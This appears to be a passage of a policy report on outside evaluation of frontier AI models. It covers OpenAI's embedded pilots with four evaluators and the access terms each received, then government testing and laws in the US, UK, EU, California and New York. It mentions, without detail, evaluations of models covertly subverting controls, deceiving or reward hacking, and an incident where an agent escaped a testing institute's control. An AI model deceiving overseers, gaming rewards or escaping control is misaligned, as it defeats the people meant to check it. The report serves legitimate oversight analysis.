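OpenAI said in September that it would open its models to outside scrutiny earlier in development. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's statement of 12 September.

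Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest pilot with published staffing, in which six people will work within OpenAI for four months, or about two person-years if they all work full time. The team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of how it intervened in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and researchers who can explain these materials.

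METR intends to assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, separately, the company's monitoring. It can sample the run's checkpoints and read transcripts from training and evaluation. METR is therefore working inside two fierce competitors at once, which lets it compare them as no one else can but also means that a leak from METR could now hurt both. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a security team would have read the disclosure carefully when deciding how much to show METR.

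Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and its researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models and so help monitor, debug and align a training run. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. It may well make models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that has discussed a sale to the company it examines has a conflict of interest to explain.

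*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, gives the fullest account of any pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will judge how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and see the raw chain of thought. They can also read selected unpublished evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts, and run some of their own tests. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to refuse less.

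The table compares these four pilots with METR's work at Anthropic. OpenAI has general protocols for all four, including a procedure for disputes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up AI research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Monitoring and debugging of a training run | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
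| Duration | From October 2026; end unclear | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks |
| Staff | Six | Six | Interpretability researchers; number unclear | Unclear | Number unclear; OpenAI approves them |
| Access | Nearly that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, checkpoints and records; approved employees | Model internals | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models; selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents |
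| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | Unclear | Unclear | METR takes no money from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose this | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; Transluce may disclose the effect |
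| Unreleased models | Unpublished details open to redaction | Access to some; limits on publication unclear | Unclear | Access to checkpoints; limits on publication unclear | No published results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | Unclear | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; direct appeal to the committee if needed |
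| Source | METR, 春夏冬 | Apollo Research, Mowshowitz | Mowshowitz, NPR | Mowshowitz, NPR | Transluce |

The strangest of these terms bars Transluce from publishing what it finds about internal-only models, even though evaluators asked to work inside companies largely because models can be dangerous before release. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which satisfies the open letter's condition on access to the board. The public will have to rely on the committee to act on the findings that Transluce cannot publish.

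### Who chose the subjects

All four pilots deal with alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI said its first assessments would focus on these subjects, during training and internal use, to complement its safety cases. It also chose the training run that METR will examine. At Anthropic, METR has reviewed chapters of the company's risk report. Harrington and Vermeulen's claim therefore still describes the pattern well. Outside evaluators now work further inside the companies, on risks that the developers had already identified.

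But the evaluators wanted to study these subjects too, as they did with tests before launch. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, partly to track whether AI is beginning to improve itself. Given a free choice of subject at Anthropic, it would quite possibly have chosen the one it got. The developer's influence is easier to see in the scope of the work than in its subject. Apollo and OpenAI both thought covert subversion was worth studying, but they disagreed about how much of it Apollo could study. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes.

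Transluce also does research on child safety, so OpenAI could have asked it to examine how an unreleased model treats teenagers. OpenAI has mostly relied on its own tests for this. Nothing suggests that Transluce proposed such work or that OpenAI refused it, and after the Hugging Face attack it was sensible to start with agents that escape control. But a shortage of qualified researchers would not explain why the first phase left out harm to children, because OpenAI had already signed up an organisation that studies it.

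### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce wrote that its access at OpenAI was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Apollo said that the terms of OpenAI's pilot fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Apollo thought the narrow scope might prevent it from reaching a conclusion. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, had the same concern.

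Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seem to have real permission to speak to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx argues that access to employees matters because employees tell outsiders what they are missing.

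Apollo may publish something it learns in a conversation only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for two days during training. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can say that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable, since engineers misremember things and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as fact. But together with the approved list, it means that OpenAI may know both who talked to Apollo and what they said.

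OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

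The appeal to missing standards is weak, because the open letter had offered a set two months earlier and Anthropic had announced an arrangement much closer to it a month earlier. A gradual start is easier to defend, since building a secure environment for outsiders takes time and OpenAI took on four organisations at once, while Anthropic began with a single team. Mowshowitz concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment, but thinks people should be glad of them because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. If assessors still need permission to speak to an engineer under the terms OpenAI offers in 2027, the pilot's restrictions will look like lasting policy.

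Anthropic compares less well on what evaluators can publish. Transluce expects to tell readers which requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo's terms rule out redactions made just because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic gave METR far wider access but then removed most of the best evidence from the published report. An evaluator with wide access may reach a sounder conclusion than one with little, even if it can publish less of what it sees, but the public benefits only as far as it trusts the evaluator.

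Evaluators have accepted terms that they criticise. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the open letter in September, and in November Transluce agreed to much weaker access than the letter called for. Refusing would have meant no access at all, and the pilot gave Transluce something to build on. Accepting also helped OpenAI announce that respected outsiders were working inside the company. The evaluators' main protection against lending their names in return for too little access is their right to describe the terms, which Apollo and Transluce used straight away.

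### The dismissed researchers

Two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, the company dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch and co-authors report that OpenAI later repeated the accusation without publishing further evidence.

All three deny it. In a joint letter, they wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of a computing error at OpenAI, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging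 Face attack, so talking to outsiders was part of his job.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Koch, Scorah and Turner disclose in their article that they help whistleblowers speak out, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in their own account. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. A company that gives outsiders more access also needs firm rules about who may tell them what, and someone with good intentions could break them.

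The dismissals matter to embedded evaluation whether or not the accusation is true. An assessor who wants to understand why a monitor failed needs an engineer willing to explain it, and an engineer who remembers the October dismissals may want written permission first. After OpenAI announced its pilots in November, Korbak called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He may be bitter, but he knows better than most people what an evaluator inside OpenAI needs from its staff.

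## How governments and laws change who gets access

No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to let evaluators into their offices, so the companies could largely set the terms. Since 2023, governments have tried to influence outside testing, first through promises from companies and later through agreements with individual developers and a few laws.

### The White House promises and who kept them

Eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September 2023, two months after the first seven, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes a promise of "internal and external security testing" before release.

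The full text named five areas that deserved significant attention: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyberattacks; tool use and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The July version left a large gap because it covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a model without any obligation to have it tested. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

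Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

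Companies met 53% of the indicators on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for the red-teaming commitment was only 35%. Eight companies showed that they had used outside red teamers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming had covered all five areas.

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Inflection, for example, scored zero for outside red teaming, although Harrington and Vermeulen had recorded its work with biosecurity experts. Some of the 16 companies also build few large models of their own. Of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include most of the leading developers, all but Amazon and Microsoft met the indicator for outside red teaming.

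The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI had used outside red teamers since 2022, so it would probably have earned that point without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for example six months after making each commitment, what they did to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway.

### The British institute's difficult first year

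In November 2023, governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government, they agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. *Safety Testing* (2023), a separate UK government statement on the talks, is much weaker. It records that companies recognised the importance of working with governments on testing, and that governments recognised their growing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place. No company committed to handing over a particular model by a particular date.

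Britain's new institute also had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, covering misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. But Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all released new models without giving the institute access first. The institute's first published results, announced in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, came from models that were already public.

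Drawing on press reports, Harrington and Vermeulen give two reasons for the companies' reluctance. Developers feared that giving Britain access would set a precedent for other countries, and they wanted to know how the institute would run its tests, how long the tests would take and how it would report the results. The second concern was reasonable, since companies can't plan a launch around a test of unknown length, and the institute could address it by explaining its procedures. The fear of a precedent is harder to remove. A company might be happy to work with one government but worry about working with fifteen, because each would have its own questions and might leak information.

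Access improved during 2024. Google and Anthropic let the British institute run some tests on Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before full release. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Joint testing partly addresses the worry about precedent, because the developer deals with two governments at once.

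By April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Later that year, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. Although the institute's record and expertise gave it influence, it had no right to test the next model because Britain had no law requiring access.

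### What government testers add

Some questions about weapons are hard for a private evaluator to ask because they depend on secret information. For example, a model might propose a way round an obstacle that once held up a state's weapons programme. If the obstacle is secret, a university biologist might not see why the answer matters. A government scientist with the right clearance could recognise its significance, and could test the model on a secure computer without revealing the secret to the developer's staff.

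In May 2026, NIST, the American standards agency that houses US CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Evaluators from across the government can take part, and developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

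OpenAI also values governments' expertise in national security and in measurement. US CAISI has tested the abilities of OpenAI's models in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This let the testers keep refining an attack that would have got an ordinary user banned, so they found flaws faster than a criminal could have. UK AISI's work in 2026 goes beyond national security to cover sabotage of safety research and how well people can monitor models.

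Government testing limits what the public learns. NIST reports how many evaluations CAISI has done but does not list the models or the results, and classified findings may never become public. CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the American government, and its agreements are partly meant to inform the government about international competition in AI. An agency with those duties may be excellent at testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent but have little interest in how a chatbot treats lonely teenagers.

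### Review before release in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that sets up a federal review of the most advanced models. According to Newsday (2026), the government can examine a model's national security risks for up to a month before public release, but developers choose whether to take part. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds that the order also encourages early access for certain operators of critical infrastructure, who might have to defend against attacks that use the model. Earlier drafts had set the review period at 90 days.

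Trump's 2026 AI order only partly resembles a mandatory requirement from the Biden years, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says the resemblance is close. Under Biden, developers had to share the results of their own safety tests, according to Harrington and Vermeulen. The 2026 order invites them to let the government do its own testing, which could produce much better evidence, but companies can decline.

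A voluntary review can still affect a launch. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. That would be longer than the 23 days METR had with GPT-5, although the order sets only a maximum, with no minimum. A company that sells to the government or fears stricter rules has reasons to cooperate that the order does not mention.

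### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these promises. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of serious harm across the Union. The Act does not require developers to use outsiders, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes instructions about them.

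Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that do not sign must show that they comply in some other way.

Under the safety chapter, independent outsiders must evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

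The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the code. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any change that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's virology test. To skip an outside biological evaluation under this exemption, OpenAI would have had to argue that three points were negligible. The weakness is that the developer makes this comparison itself, and a quick benchmark could miss an ability that an outside evaluator would have found.

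The second exemption applies if a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security and a commitment to protect confidential information. Because few specialists are available, this exemption could become important, especially for a developer that sets very demanding security conditions.

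The code requires "adequate" access, which may include, "as appropriate", a model's activations and gradients, its output probabilities, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The appropriate access depends on the risk and the method of testing. An evaluator checking for biological knowledge may need only a helpful-only model, while one looking for hidden aims has a stronger case for seeing the activations. The list ranges from AL1 to AL3 in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, so a cautious developer can cite it to support limited access and an ambitious evaluator can cite it to support deeper access. Developers must also weigh the security risks of giving deeper access to the model.

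The code's guideline of at least 20 business days is meant to give evaluators time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission.

The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a model
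- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to change many people's beliefs or behaviour by deceptive means

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code suggests considering dangers to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and its examples include mental health, discrimination and privacy. A developer needs an outside evaluation of these dangers only if it concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

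Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model for them. But developers do not need its approval before launching a model.

PPC Land reports that the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. UK AISI had already published its findings on the model in April. The EU's legal powers did not get it access first, but this is a weak test of what the AI Act can achieve, because Anthropic had not released the model to the public and the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun.

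### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments, though it could comply by reporting that none did.

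The duty is still useful because it makes the company state an omission that readers might otherwise overlook. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks and disclosure. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to test a model before release.

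### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

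It originally had no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, the companies accepted the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, takes from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
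| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these safeguards and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. Companies must also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing which standards to apply. The commitments in the table do not define independence or set qualifications for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain if the government required accreditation, but the question is a good one. Evaluators themselves disagree about how independent they need to be, as the disputes over AEF-1 show.

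An audit under the accord also does not have to include testing an unreleased model. An auditor could simply confirm that a company followed its own procedures before every launch. OpenAI presented its embedded pilots, which do include work on models, as meeting its commitments under the accord, but another signatory could meet the same commitments by hiring an accounting firm to inspect its paperwork.

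### Do the rules widen the list of risks?

The table compares the main measures with the risk priorities that developers had already set for themselves.

| Measure | Outside testing before release | Risks it names |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Promised, with no enforcement | Biological, chemical and radiological; cyber; tool use; self-replication; societal risks such as bias |
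| American executive order, June 2026 | Government review if the developer agrees | National security |
| EU code of practice | Required of signatories, with two exemptions | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and others the developer identifies |
| SB 53 | Disclosure only | Catastrophic harm from weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, or a model evading control |
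| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure only | Close to SB 53 |
| White House Accord | Audit of internal controls | None in the published deadlines |

For the most part, these lists have written developers' existing priorities into law. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, which focused on weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy, and lawmakers in the EU and California later chose nearly the same subjects. Legislators consulted many of the same experts who had advised the companies, so the overlap may reflect sound judgement about the gravest dangers.

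Societal risks have received less attention since 2023. Bias was one of the five areas in the White House commitments, and the British institute's first agreements with developers covered effects on society. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American order of 2026 concerns national security. Harrington and Vermeulen's claim was about companies, but this evidence suggests that governments that test models have narrowed their interests in much the same direction.

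OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Three months later, the European code required every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind added that risk to its own framework in September. The timing is consistent with the code having influenced Google DeepMind, though the company may already have been planning the change.

California's SB 53 also sets a lower threshold for severity than OpenAI's framework. The law covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that shut down several hospitals might therefore count as catastrophic under the law but not under the framework. The law covers nearly the same kinds of risk, but developers have to take smaller disasters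 of each kind seriously.

These measures do not guarantee outside testing for risks to children. Under the European code, a developer could decide that its chatbot poses a systemic risk to young people's mental health, in which case it would normally need an outside evaluation. If it decides otherwise, the code does not automatically require a child psychologist to test the model. The American measures do not address the issue.

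### Should access be compulsory?

One argument for requiring outside tests by law is that developers don't bear all the losses a flawed model can cause. A developer that would launch a model whatever a test found has no reason of its own to pay for one, even if a flaw could harm society far more than a delay would. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Competition also discourages testing. If one developer waits 20 business days for an evaluator and its rival doesn't, the one that waits loses a month of sales, whereas a rule would delay both. A rule would also prevent a developer from dropping a tester just when a model becomes alarming.

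Opponents of testing rules can point to products that arrive late or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU relative to the United States, and 7% in the UK. Meta's rate in the EU was about 26%. These figures do not isolate the effect of testing rules, and other causes must matter because the UK had no law like the AI Act. The longest EU delay for a leading model was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but developers there could use the model immediately through its API. A month's delay for testing would be a real drawback, but a modest one for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

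Legally requiring access might also damage the cooperation that makes testing work. OpenAI's engineers worked closely with UK AISI and built special test configurations for it. A law can require a company to provide an account and a model, but it cannot easily require engineers to be helpful. A developer that gives access only because it must may have its lawyers answer testers' questions. This objection is serious if a legal minimum would replace voluntary work, but weaker if the two would coexist, since a legal requirement does not stop developers from doing more voluntarily.

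The scarcity of evaluators and the danger of the tests are more immediate obstacles. If every developer needed an outside evaluation for every major release, the few capable organisations would be overwhelmed, and weaker ones would form to meet the demand, some of them presumably offering quick approval. UK AISI's cyber exercise in July 2026 showed that even a well-funded institute can lose control of an agent, so a law that required developers to give dozens of new testers models without safeguards could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

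A government that can demand early access may also use it for political purposes other than safety. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists, among the president's achievements, an order that stops federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Officials with that aim might be tempted to press a developer about its model's opinions while they decide how long a security review should take. Independent evaluators, published criteria and a firm time limit would reduce this risk.

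These objections are strongest against requiring developers to admit any tester to any model. They are much weaker against requiring developers either to arrange a qualified outside evaluation of the most capable models or to give a regulator a reason for not doing so. Signatories of the European code have already agreed to something close to this. The regulator could publish the reasons and let a few approved evaluators choose some of the subjects.
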